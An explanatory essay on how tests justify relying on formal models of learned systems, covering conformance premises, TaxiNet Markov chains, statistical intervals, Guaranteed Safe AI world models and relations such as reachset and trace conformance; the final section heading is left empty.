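# How tests across many conditions can justify relying on a formal model of a learned system

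## What a formal model of a learned system is and what it means to rely on one

A formal model of a learned system is a mathematical description of the system's behaviour, precise enough for people to derive proofs or numerical predictions from it. A learned system is one whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data, such as a vision network in an aircraft or a language model. Most such systems are too large to analyse directly, and their surroundings are even harder to analyse, so engineers and researchers analyse a simpler model and apply the results to the system. This is justified only as far as the model and the system agree. Computer scientists have good methods for proving things about models, but whether a model agrees with a physical machine is an empirical question, and the evidence has to come largely from tests.

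### A proof about a lane-keeping vehicle

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) wanted to prove that a vehicle steered using a camera never leaves its lane. The camera photographs the road, a neural network called LaneNet finds the lane markings, and further processing turns them into two numbers: the vehicle's distance from the lane centre and the error in its heading. A short steering program converts these numbers into a steering angle. The steering program is a few lines of arithmetic, and a textbook formula describes the vehicle's motion. The network is harder to describe formally, because each input image is 512 by 256 pixels in three colours, or about 393,000 numbers, and nobody can define a lane in terms of pixels. The camera is harder still, because no one has a formula for how lighting, road surface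 and weather affect the image.

A small model, M, replaces the camera and the network together. Given the vehicle's true state x and the environment e, M returns a set of estimates that perception might produce. The centre of each set comes from linear regression on the network's recorded outputs. The safety requirement determines the set's size, which is the largest around that centre for which the steering program still keeps the vehicle safe. CBMC, a tool that checks programs exhaustively, then confirms that the vehicle stays out of the unsafe region when M replaces the camera and network.

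Write f for the vehicle's motion, g for the steering program, s for the camera and h for the network. The real vehicle moves by

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t,\, g(h(s(x_t, e)))),$$

while the model allows every step $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, g(z))$ with z in M(x_t, e). If the network's estimate always falls inside M's set, each path of the real vehicle is also a path of the model, and a proof that no path of the model leaves the lane covers the real vehicle as well. The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

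1. The model has the property (the *model premise*).
2. The system conforms to the model in a way that preserves the property (the *conformance premise*).
3. Therefore the system has the property.

Here, verification means showing that the formal model has a stated property, so it supports only the model premise. Validation means gathering evidence that the model agrees with the real system, and the conformance premise depends on that evidence. The model must agree with the system in a way that preserves the property. A model that correctly gives the vehicle's average distance from the centre may work well for estimating tyre wear but be useless for showing that the vehicle never crosses the line.

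Hsieh and colleagues offer statistical evidence from a driving simulator that M contains the network's behaviour, and say openly that they do not try to prove it. In some parts of the state space M matched the network poorly, because the safety requirement forced the sets to be small. The match rose above 90% in other conditions, with a finer model, a narrower range of environments and a different form of the safety requirement. Even that match is not enough for the argument above, which needs the estimate to fall inside the set every time. When the estimate falls outside, the vehicle may well recover at the next frame, but the proof no longer covers it. Larger sets would contain more of the network's outputs and make the conformance premise easier to defend, but the vehicle in the model would then leave the lane.

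*Case Study* (2019) describes tests on a real racing car in which the conformance premise failed. The car's neural network controllers had passed verification and steered by LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser beams. With all reflective surfaces covered, the car drove safely roughly 90% of the time, and LiDAR faults that the team could not eliminate caused the remaining crashes. In the unmodified surroundings it crashed more often, because reflections gave it consistently bad distances. The proof was correct for the model, but the car did not match the model. The team then found patterns of LiDAR faults that reproduced the unsafe behaviour in simulation. They could not train a controller that withstood these faults, so the verified property no longer held once the model included them.

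### Training data, test data and conditions of use

The rules of hand-written software are in its code, so an inspector can compare the code with a specification. A learned system gets its rules from examples during training. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, a review of 217 papers, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) conclude that a specification must therefore also cover the data and the learning process.

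Suppose a lane network learns from training data made up of 10,000 labelled photographs of dry roads in daylight. Its developers then check its answers on test data, another 1,000 photographs kept back from the same drives. A customer later drives home at dusk, in the rain, over fresh yellow markings. A good score on the test data is very little evidence of how the network will perform in these conditions of use. Statisticians speak of distribution shift when the situations met in use follow a different distribution from those in the tests. Tambon and colleagues report that the US aviation regulator's proposed criteria include correctness "under foreseeable operating conditions", which requires someone to identify those conditions in advance.

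Building a formal model of the network repeats this arrangement one level up. The regression chose M to agree with recorded outputs of LaneNet, so M's agreement with those records shows little. A held-out test, whose result played no part in building or adjusting the model, provides much stronger evidence. The model's domain of validation is the set of conditions in which people have tested its agreement with the network. This domain can extend beyond the conditions covered by the network's training data. For example, a network trained only on daytime data may perform badly at night. A formal model that predicts how badly, and has passed tests at night, still conforms to the network, because conformance requires only that the model describe the network correctly.

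### Markov chains, Markov decision processes and interval models

M deals in sets of possibilities. Many other formal models deal in probabilities, and the simplest of these is the Markov chain: a list of states, with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other one at every step. The next state depends only on the present state, and how the system got there makes no difference. Here is an invented chain for the lane-keeping vehicle:

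| From | To centre | To edge | To off the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Edge | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Off the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Repeated multiplication gives a vehicle that starts at the centre about a 5.6% chance of leaving the lane within 100 steps. The calculation is exact for the chain, but its accuracy for the vehicle depends on the numbers in the table and on the assumption that the past makes no difference. That assumption is often doubtful for perception, because a network that misreads a shadow in one frame will probably misread it in the next.

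A Markov decision process adds a choice of actions in each state. Each action has its own row of probabilities, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ from state s by action a. At the edge, the vehicle might steer back at full speed, with the probabilities in the table, or brake first, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.299 and 0.001. A rule that fixes the action in every state turns the process back into a Markov chain, and the rule "always brake at the edge" lowers the 5.6% to about 0.7%. Analysts also use choices to represent things they cannot predict, such as a pedestrian's next step, and then calculate the worst case over all the choices.

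An interval model gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value. Suppose the 0.01 in the table came from 1,000 observations at the edge, in ten of which the vehicle left the lane. The true probability could easily be half that or nearly twice it. If it can be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.02, with the chance of staying at the edge making up the difference, the chance of leaving the lane within 100 steps is between about 2.9% and 10.8%. This range is less precise than a single figure, but much easier to defend with a limited set of test records.

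### The main families of model

Probabilistic models of perception describe how often a vision system returns each estimate in each true state. Combining such a model with a steering program and a formula for motion gives a Markov chain or a related model. Researchers have built these for TaxiNet, a network that helps guide an aircraft along a taxiway. Reachable-set models omit frequencies and instead enclose every state the system could reach. The analyst then checks that the enclosure contains nothing unsafe.

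An extracted automaton is a machine with finitely many states that a researcher derives by querying a trained network. If a network has learned to accept strings with an even number of a's, the automaton needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and anyone can read the whole machine on a sheet of paper. Statistical models of language-model performance are instead meant mostly to predict scores. A common type gives each language model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and puts the probability of a correct answer at 1/(1 + e^(−(θ−b))). A language model whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty should answer correctly about 73% of the time.

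Agreement between a formal model and a learned system means something different in each family of models. It can mean close frequencies, containment, identical answers to the same strings, or accurate forecasts of scores. So "the model was validated" is incomplete unless we know which property someone wants to infer about the system from the model.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its world model

The lane-keeping proof concerns one vehicle and a handful of variables. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending the same reasoning to AI systems in general. Its framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a quantitative bound showing that the system meets the specification relative to the world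 model. The AI system may remain a black box as long as the verifier can establish that its outputs are acceptable. In that case, it is mainly the world model that must match reality. Under the paper's definition, the world model should cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification, overestimating the possibilities where feasible.

Their case for such a model starts from the limits of testing. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without intervention, we can infer a low failure rate in the same operating domain. But if human drivers get used to such cars and grow more aggressive around them, that inference could fail. A world model fitted to the drivers' old habits would also fail at that point, unless its builders had allowed for every way people might drive.

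Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Level 0 has no explicit model. At level 1 the model is a trained black-box simulator, at level 2 a learned generator of causal models, and at level 3 a set of causal models that human experts have fully audited. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law, meaning that it never leaves out anything that could really happen. Level 5 uses no world model and instead requires safety in all possible worlds. Level 4 still depends on observation. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even with a perfect theory of physics, no one could determine whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells, which come from data.

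The paper suggests several ways to handle the possibility that the model is wrong. One is that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens as the model becomes less reliable. In the paper's simplest example, the model errs with probability at most ε at each of n steps, and a policy proved safe in the model is then safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. At ten steps a second, an error rate of one in a thousand leaves a bound of about 37% after 100 seconds, while one in a million leaves 99.9%. This formula requires ε to bound the chance of error at each step given that the model has been right at every earlier step. If ε bounds only the overall error rate at each step, the guaranteed probability drops to 1 − nε, which is zero in the first of these cases. No proof about the model yields ε, so someone has to estimate it by comparing the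 model with the world.

They also argue that accurate models must be possible, because an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would itself need accurate predictions. This seems to be their weakest reply, since people may not be able to inspect or test a model inside a powerful AI system. It is harder to dispute their last point, that every strategy for safe AI depends on beliefs about the world and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

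Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objected that the framework only moves the problem, because its users must still convince him that the world model matches the real world well enough. Nora Ammann, one of the paper's authors, answered in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model does not have to be exact. A model that claims only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. M's sets and interval models use the same idea, which makes the conformance premise easier to satisfy. But a cautious model also forbids some harmless things. Ammann gives the example of a rule that blocks any virus able to enter human cells, which would also rule out some useful gene therapies. She limits the approach to domains that science understands well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and does not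 think it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* was even more sceptical about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Steve Omohundro, another author of the framework, replied in a comment on the essay that engineers should design systems whose safety can be verified. Another commenter answered that one can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But to prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet, the model would have to include that server and every other system the program might touch. Omohundro's advice helps engineers with the systems they design, but not with a server that belongs to somebody else.

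The plan has since narrowed in practice. Dalrymple had been running a programme along these lines at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the programme dropped its plan to fund specialised AI systems, because general ones were improving faster than expected, and turned to a broader set of tools for mathematical assurance. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, adds that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind such verified gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now begins with cybersecurity, where formally verified components, including the operating-system kernel seL4, have withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Because the testers attacked the actual machines, this record counts as validation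 as well as verification. The thesis still lists as an open problem how to give outsiders good reason to trust that a proof "actually pertains to the system in question".

The conformance premise also arises in research on learned world models. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, partly because a planner searching for the best outcome tends to find actions that its model is too optimistic about. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's central corridor. The robot discovers a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but it has hardly ever been there, and forklifts use the route. Delgrange would have the verifier mark the route as uncertified until the model has been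 checked against it, and would repeat such checks as long as the robot keeps learning.

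## Building a model from test records: the TaxiNet taxiing network

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along airport taxiways. From each photograph taken by a camera on the aircraft, the network estimates how many metres the aircraft is from the centre line and how many degrees its heading is off. A controller uses these estimates to steer. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces the camera and the network with a model built from test counts. Hsieh and colleagues used sets of possible estimates for the lane-keeping vehicle. This model instead gives every mistake a probability, so the analysis can calculate the probability that the aircraft fails.

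### Counting the network's mistakes

Boeing supplied 11,108 images for which the aircraft's true position was known. Because the controller works in coarse steps, the team sorted headings into three bins: straight (within about 11.7° of the centre line), left and right (each from there out to 35°). They sorted distances from the centre line into five bins, each 3.2 metres wide, reaching 8 metres to either side. The study analyses two failures beyond these limits: an aircraft more than 8 metres out has left the taxiway, and one that has turned more than 35° is hard to bring back.

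Counting how often each true heading led to each estimate gives a table known as a confusion matrix:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. When the aircraft points straight, the network classifies its heading correctly with probability 4,748/7,035 = 0.675. When the aircraft points left, the network classifies its heading as straight with probability 91/2,101 = 0.043. A similar table with five rows covers distance. The size of the model depends only on the number of bins, so a network with a thousand times as many parameters would not need a larger table.

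TaxiNet recognises a left heading 96% of the time but a right heading only 52% of the time. Păsăreanu and colleagues think the position of the camera may explain the difference. They also note that the network never places an aircraft on the wrong side of the centre line. It did, however, mistake 211 right headings for left ones.

### From the table to a Markov chain

The table describes single photographs, but an aircraft fails through a sequence of mistakes and steering commands. Write α(y | s) for the probability that the network gives estimate y in true state s, g for the controller and f for the aircraft's motion. The probability of moving from s to s′ in one step is then the total probability of all the estimates that make the controller steer the aircraft to s′:

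$$P(s, s') = \sum_{y\,:\,f(s,\,g(y)) = s'} \alpha(y \mid s).$$

Take an invented controller that looks only at heading. If the estimate is "left" it turns the aircraft one bin to the right, if the estimate is "right" it turns one bin to the left, and otherwise it does nothing. With the probabilities above, this gives a complete Markov chain:

| From | To straight | To left | To right | Beyond 35° |
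|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.675 | 0.021 | 0.304 | 0 |
| Left | 0.957 | 0.043 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0.516 | 0 | 0.377 | 0.107 |

An aircraft that starts straight can fail within two moves in one way. The network wrongly reports "left" (probability 0.304), the controller turns the aircraft right, the network reports "left" again (probability 0.107), and the controller turns it further right and past the limit. The probability of this sequence is 0.304 × 0.107, or about 3.3%. The 91 images of left headings that the network misclassified as straight do much less harm, because the controller leaves the aircraft where it is for one more step. A table of errors is therefore of little use for judging safety until someone combines it with a controller.

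The real chain also tracks distance. Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed it with PRISM, a program that calculates exact probabilities for such models, for an aircraft that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead. They looked only a short way ahead because the system steers the aircraft between one waypoint and the next. The study plots its failure probabilities as curves, but the extended version, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), includes the chain's code. Working through that code for three moves gives a probability of about 0.9% that the aircraft leaves the taxiway and about 1.7% that it turns too far.

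The team then added a run-time check, a set of rules describing patterns in TaxiNet's neuron values that tend to accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If a photograph matches a rule, the system takes another, and after a fixed number of matches in a row it hands over to a fail-safe such as the pilot. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed the check. A new table built only from these images contains fewer errors, and the probability over three moves drops to about 0.4% for leaving the taxiway and 0.8% for turning too far.

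The study found that the system would very rarely have to hand over to the pilot. This result is less secure than the drop in failures, because the chain gives every new photograph the same 82.1% chance of passing, which makes the probability of three photographs failing in a row only 0.6%. But low sun could spoil several photographs in a row, and the pilot would then have to take over more often than the chain predicts.

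### How far off the probabilities could be

The 0.043 comes from one sample of 2,101 images, and another sample would have given a slightly different number. A Clopper-Pearson interval shows which true probabilities are compatible with the count. Let X be the number of errors in 2,101 independent images, each with error probability p. The limits of the 95% interval are the values that satisfy

$$\Pr(X \ge 91 \mid p_{\text{low}}) = 0.025, \qquad \Pr(X \le 91 \mid p_{\text{high}}) = 0.025.$$

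A count as high as 91 would be unlikely if the true probability were below the lower limit, and a count as low as 91 would be unlikely if it were above the upper limit. Here the interval runs from about 0.035 to 0.053. Unlike simpler formulas, this procedure captures the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is.

A system-level result depends on many entries being right at once. If each of the nine entries in the heading table has a 5% chance of lying outside its interval, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 45%. The usual correction is to divide the permitted 5% by the number of intervals, so each of the nine is calculated at about 99.4% confidence. This widens the interval for 0.043 only modestly, to about 0.032 to 0.057, and allows a claim about the whole table.

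The intervals for the entries must then be combined into an interval for the chain's probability of failure. In the invented example only two entries matter over two moves, so each needs a confidence of 97.5%. The 0.304 could be anywhere from 0.292 to 0.317, and the 0.107 from 0.092 to 0.124. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives a failure probability between about 2.7% and 3.9%, with at least 95% confidence. Over more moves the same entries recur in different products, and the calculation needs software. Păsăreanu and colleagues used FACT, a tool that takes the counts and the chain with its probabilities left as symbols, and returns an interval for the probability of failure. At confidence levels from 95% to 99%, the intervals stayed below roughly 4% for leaving the taxiway and 6% for turning too far, and the run-time check made them narrower. FACT could not get beyond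 the three-move case within two hours, whereas PRISM analyses a horizon ten times as long in under a tenth of a second if each probability is a single number.

These intervals also leave out every transition that never occurred in the data. TaxiNet mistook none of the 2,101 left headings for right ones, so the chain gives this mistake zero probability. But zero errors in 2,101 images is compatible with a true probability of up to about 0.0018. With the invented controller, this mistake would send a left-pointing aircraft directly past the limit. Including it would add almost nothing to the 3.3% here, but in a system meant to fail once in a million runs, omitting it would matter more than everything else in the table.

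### What the study assumes

All of these calculations depend on assumptions that Păsăreanu and colleagues state. The images must be representative of what the camera will see in use, each must be an independent draw, and their distribution must stay fixed over time. Photographs taken seconds apart on the same taxiway are hardly independent, so the 11,108 images may provide only as much information as a much smaller independent sample. To keep the chain small, the team also treated errors in distance and angle as independent of each other, although they point out that a table for the pair would be more precise. They call the result an "average-case" analysis and say that Boeing was more interested in the trends than in the exact probabilities. Based on the confusion matrices, Boeing began to retrain the network.

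More images would narrow the intervals but would not make these assumptions any truer. The assumption of a fixed distribution is the most doubtful, because the light changes as it gets dark each evening.

### Bright light, darkness and the pooled table

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and built a separate table for each. They also combined distance and angle into 15 states, which removes the assumption that errors in the two are unrelated. TaxiNet got the heading right in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. The figure for all the images together, 70%, understates its accuracy on bright images and overstates it on dark ones.

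The kinds of mistake also differ between bright and dark images. When the aircraft was on the centre line and pointing straight, the network got both right in 964 bright images and estimated that the aircraft was pointing left in 44. In the dark, it made this mistake 621 times and was right only 499 times. When the aircraft was somewhat left of the line and pointing straight, the most frequent estimate that Watson and colleagues print for the dark is "on the line, pointing left", which is wrong on both counts and occurred 765 times. These two groups of dark images account for 1,386 of the 2,139 cases in the original table where the network mistook "straight" for "left", so the 0.304 in the chain above comes largely from dark images.

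Watson and colleagues then calculated the probability of failure over two scenarios of 20 steps each. In the table below, a nominal start means that the aircraft begins centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%. A start near the centre means that it begins within 4.8 metres of the line with that same probability, and it may point in any direction within the limit. The figures are for the worst start that fits each description.

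| Lighting | Nominal start | Start near the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 |
| Pooled throughout | 0.307 | 0.462 |

From a nominal start, the pooled model gives a failure probability ten times that of the bright model and little more than half that of the dark one. An operator who relied on it would greatly overestimate the risk at noon and dangerously underestimate it at night. The pooled model is still a fair guide to the average failure probability over many runs, as long as the mix of bright and dark runs matches the mix of photographs. The accuracies imply that about 43% of Boeing's images were bright, and averaging the all-bright and all-dark results in that proportion gives 0.33, close to the pooled 0.307. But that mix reflects how Boeing collected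 its data. If Boeing had taken twice as many photographs in the dark, the pooled failure probability would have been higher, even with the same aircraft and network.

The order of the conditions also matters, and averaging over them would miss its effect. Darkness followed by bright light is worse than the reverse, presumably because an aircraft that gets through the dark stretch is often far off the line when the light returns.

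Watson and colleagues warn that their probabilities "should be taken with a grain of salt", because they heavily simplified both the aircraft and its controller. The difference between the bright and dark results is much more trustworthy than any single figure in the table.

### A bound for any order of conditions

Nobody knows in advance how often the lighting will change during a taxi run. Testing every possible sequence is impractical, since ten scenarios, each of one of two kinds, can form 1,024 sequences. Watson and colleagues instead analyse each condition once and then combine the results.

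They first build a Markov chain for each condition and run it for the 20 steps of a scenario. They keep only a vector b and a matrix A as a summary. For each starting state, b gives the probability of failing at some point during the scenario, and A gives the probability of surviving and ending in each non-failure state. If x is the distribution over starting states, the probability of failure is x·b.

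When the order is known, the summaries can be multiplied together. Bright light followed by darkness has the failure vector

$$b_{\text{bright}} + A_{\text{bright}}\, b_{\text{dark}},$$

because the aircraft either fails in the bright part or survives it and fails in the dark part. The figures in the table above come from this calculation.

When the order is unknown, they look for a set of starting distributions with two properties. From any distribution in the set, every scenario must fail with probability at most ε. The aircraft that survive must also be distributed in a way that belongs to the set again, so that the same reasoning applies to the next scenario, whichever it is. After k scenarios in any order, the probability of failure is then at most

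$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

Watson and colleagues illustrate the check with a scenario that has two working states. From state 1, the system fails with probability 0.2, and otherwise ends in state 1 with probability 0.6 or state 2 with probability 0.2. From state 2, it fails with probability 0.1, and otherwise ends in state 1 with probability 0.2 or state 2 with probability 0.7. Among starting distributions that put at most 0.7 on either state, the worst puts 0.7 on state 1 and gives a failure probability of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. (The paper gives the bound as 0.15, which seems to be a slip.) A system that has not failed is then in state 1 with probability 0.48/0.83, or about 0.58, which is within the limit of 0.7. Every other starting distribution in the set also leads to one within the limit, so the probability of a failure during three such scenarios in a row is at most 1 − 0.83³,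 or about 43%.

The method succeeds with ε = 0.306 for TaxiNet in any sequence of bright and dark scenarios, which bounds the probability of failure at 52% after two scenarios and 97% after ten. The 52% is lower than the table's 55% for two dark scenarios because it covers only starts from which one dark scenario fails with probability at most 0.306, while the nominal start includes some with a higher probability of failure. If the light stays bright, the method also succeeds with ε = 0.01 from a suitably restricted start, and the probability of failure over ten scenarios is then at most 9.6%. The bound for mixed lighting is nearly worthless as a guarantee, but it does give an operator reason not to use this version of TaxiNet in the dark.

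The same method gave a more useful result for a simulated model racing car that steers by LiDAR. Watson and colleagues collected test data separately for straights, left turns and right turns, and obtained a bound for every track that could be built from these pieces. The bound was 74% per segment with all three kinds of piece and 13% without left turns, and on straights alone it was zero for any number of segments. A team could respond by improving the car on left turns. In the model, the car is always given the type of segment it is on, but a real car would have to infer this from its sensor.

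The TaxiNet bound covers any order of lighting conditions, but only those on the list, and it allows the light to change between bright and dark every 20 steps. The list does not include dusk or a wet taxiway that reflects the landing lights, and there is no reason to think that failures at dusk must fall between those in bright light and in darkness. A new condition needs its own images and table before the bound covers it. Watson and colleagues also assume that a single table describes each lighting condition throughout, and they leave gradual changes for future work.

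### Guarding against optimistic estimates

Another weakness is that the chain treats all headings in a bin alike. It classes an aircraft pointing 1° off the line and one pointing 11° off as "straight" and gives them the same error probabilities, although the network may well do worse on one of them. Dividing the data by lighting does not fix this, and neither does a Clopper-Pearson interval, which only bounds the average error probability over the bin.

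Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, deal with this in a model of emergency braking. Their car approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes only when a network detects it. In one test they set the true detection probability themselves, and it falls from 62% at 30 metres to 38% at 40 metres. If one bin covers this whole range, its average is about 50%. Adding more data narrows the interval around 50% until it excludes the true probability at both ends of the range.

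The method divides the distances into bins and calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection probability in each bin, corrected for the number of bins. It then fits a logistic regression curve to all the data and widens each bin's interval in both directions by the amount the curve rises or falls within that bin. In the example, the curve changes by 24 percentage points, so a narrow interval around 50% grows to about 26% to 74% and contains the true probability everywhere in the bin. PRISM then calculates the lowest and highest probabilities of a safe stop that the resulting interval model allows.

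Cleaveland and colleagues call a model conservative if its lowest probability of safety is no higher than the true probability. They prove that, with the chosen confidence, the true probability of safety lies inside the calculated range. The proof requires a sound model of the car's motion and braking. It also assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much within each bin as the true detection probability does. This assumption about perception replaces the much stronger one that the network behaves identically throughout the bin.

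The method was tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, with YOLO11, a standard object detector. The models were built from 500 drives towards a parked car at a constant 6 metres per second, which produced 181,000 recorded detections and misses. The held-out test consisted of 500 runs of the braking system, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, and 330 of them ended in a crash. Models that used single estimated probabilities, as earlier work had done, never gave a range that contained the true rate of safe stops. Models with Clopper-Pearson intervals but no widening gave a range that contained it only when the bins were small, while the full method did so at every bin width.

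Its ranges are wide, especially with large bins. Bin size is a compromise, because small bins hold few data points, which makes their Clopper-Pearson intervals wide, while large bins need more widening. The 181,000 records come from only 500 drives, about 360 from each. Successive frames of one approach are so alike that intervals calculated as if the frames were independent are probably too narrow. The widening may have made up for this in CARLA, but the proof does not guarantee that it will elsewhere.

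## Kinds of agreement between model and system

The lane-keeping proof works only if every estimate from the network falls inside the model's set. The TaxiNet chain instead requires the network to make each mistake as often as the table of counts implies. A model can meet one of these requirements and fail the other. Conformance is a defined relation of agreement between model and system that lets certain properties carry over from one to the other. Anyone testing for it must first choose a relation. *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), a survey covering computer-controlled machines, compares several and gives guidance on choosing among them.

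### Reachset, trace and simulation conformance

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) defines three relations of increasing strictness and illustrates them with a pendulum. A simplified pendulum is enough to tell them apart. It hangs at rest until a knock moves it 1° to the left or right, and a sensor then reads its angle twice, one second apart. The modeller assumes that friction holds the pendulum where the knock left it. With left as −1 and right as 1, the model allows two pairs of readings, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The real pendulum swings to the other side, so its readings are (1, −1) or (−1, 1).

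Reachset conformance compares the possible outputs at each time separately. Write Y_k for the set of outputs that are possible at time k. The relation holds if

$$Y_k(\text{system}) \subseteq Y_k(\text{model})$$

at every time k and for every test case, meaning every planned starting state and sequence of inputs. The pendulum satisfies it, because the model allows both −1 and 1 at each reading and the real pendulum never gives anything else. A proof that the model's readings never exceed 1° therefore covers the real pendulum too.

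Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues formalised this relation in *Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata* (2016). Lützow and Althoff point out in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) that it is both sufficient and necessary for carrying over safety properties (statements that the system never produces some forbidden output) from the model to the system. It is necessary because, if the system can produce an output that the model rules out, a safety property forbidding that output holds for the model but not for the system.

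Trace conformance compares whole sequences of outputs. If T is the set of all sequences that are possible in a test case, the relation requires

$$T(\text{system}) \subseteq T(\text{model}).$$

The pendulum fails trace conformance because its readings (1, −1) are not among the model's two pairs. A proof from the model that two successive readings always fall on the same side would be wrong about the real pendulum every time. Comparing reachable sets would not expose this error, because they record which readings are possible at each time but not which readings can follow which. When trace conformance holds, safety properties proved for the model also hold for the system, and so do statements about order, such as "after every warning, the brakes engage within three steps". Logicians write such statements in linear temporal logic.

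Simulation conformance also covers the system's internal state, which for the pendulum includes its true angle, not just the sensor's reading. Suppose the modeller repairs the model by allowing sensor errors of up to 2°, but still assumes that friction holds the pendulum in place. The model can now produce the readings (1, −1) if the pendulum stays at 1° and the second reading is 2° too low. Trace conformance holds, because the model allows every pair of readings that the real pendulum gives. Simulation conformance fails, because the real pendulum changes sides and the modelled one never does, so a proof about the true angle does not carry over to the real pendulum.

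The formal condition is again containment, but here each sequence lists the state and the output together. A model must therefore reproduce both in the same run, with a single set of disturbances.

Every simulation-conformant model is also trace-conformant, and every trace-conformant model is reachset-conformant. Simulation conformance is the hardest to test because it requires measuring the system's state, which is easiest when the "system" is itself a detailed simulator. Once the states are known, a tester can test one step at a time, restarting the model in each measured state and checking whether it allows the next state and output. If every step passes, the steps together form a run that the model allows. The lane-keeping proof relies on the same reasoning.

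### Closeness within a tolerance

A reading a thousandth of a degree outside the model's set is enough to break all three relations. Engineers who compare a simulated recording with a real one often want to know instead whether the two are nearly the same. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) gives a definition with one tolerance for time, τ, and another for value, ε. Two recordings y₁ and y₂ are close if for every time t in the first there is a time s in the second with

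$$|t - s| \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad |y_1(t) - y_2(s)| \le \varepsilon,$$

and the same holds with the recordings exchanged. Recordings that are close under some pair of tolerances remain close under any larger pair, so a program can home in on the smallest pair by repeated halving.

The tolerance in time matters because a sudden change that arrives slightly late briefly produces a large difference in value. *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in the search for software that cheats in diesel emission tests. Such software is likely to recognise the official test drive, so a slightly different drive should produce much higher emissions. An earlier definition of cheating compared the two drives moment by moment and required similar emissions only as long as the speeds stayed within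 a threshold of each other. A driver who ran slightly behind schedule exceeded the threshold, and from then on the car passed regardless of its emissions. A tolerance in time keeps such a drive within the comparison.

This kind of closeness ignores the order of readings. Suppose the modeller now lets the pendulum swing, and one simulated run gives the readings 1 and then −1, while the real run gives −1 and then 1. If τ is one second, each reading has an exact match in the other recording, so the two are close even if ε is tiny. But the pendulum went right first in the model and left first in reality. Biewer and colleagues describe a stricter relation, Skorokhod conformance, which would reject this pair because it allows the time axis to stretch or shrink by up to τ but doesn't allow the order to change.

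*Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric (full version)* (2015) proves that recordings close in this stricter sense satisfy similar temporal-logic statements. If τ is 0.1 seconds, ε is 0.5°, and the model's angle falls below 5° within 2 seconds of the start, then the real angle falls below 5.5° within 2.1 seconds. If the 2 seconds separated two events in the middle of the run, the limit would be 2.2 seconds, because the events could each shift by 0.1 seconds in opposite directions. A property carries over to the real system only in this loosened form, so the model must meet the requirement with some margin.

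Signals with only a few possible values need separate treatment. In *Towards an Approximate Conformance Relation for Hybrid I/O Automata*, Mohaqeqi and Mousavi (2016) give the example of two thermostats whose temperature curves are close. One sends the command OFF after two seconds and the other sends nothing, but the temperatures still count as close. They therefore treat each command as a signal that jumps between zero and infinity, so a missing command exceeds any finite tolerance. They also prove that closeness can be chained if the tolerances accumulate. If a simple model is close to a detailed simulator and the simulator is close to a machine, the simple model is also close to the machine, but within a larger tolerance.

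### What measurements can establish

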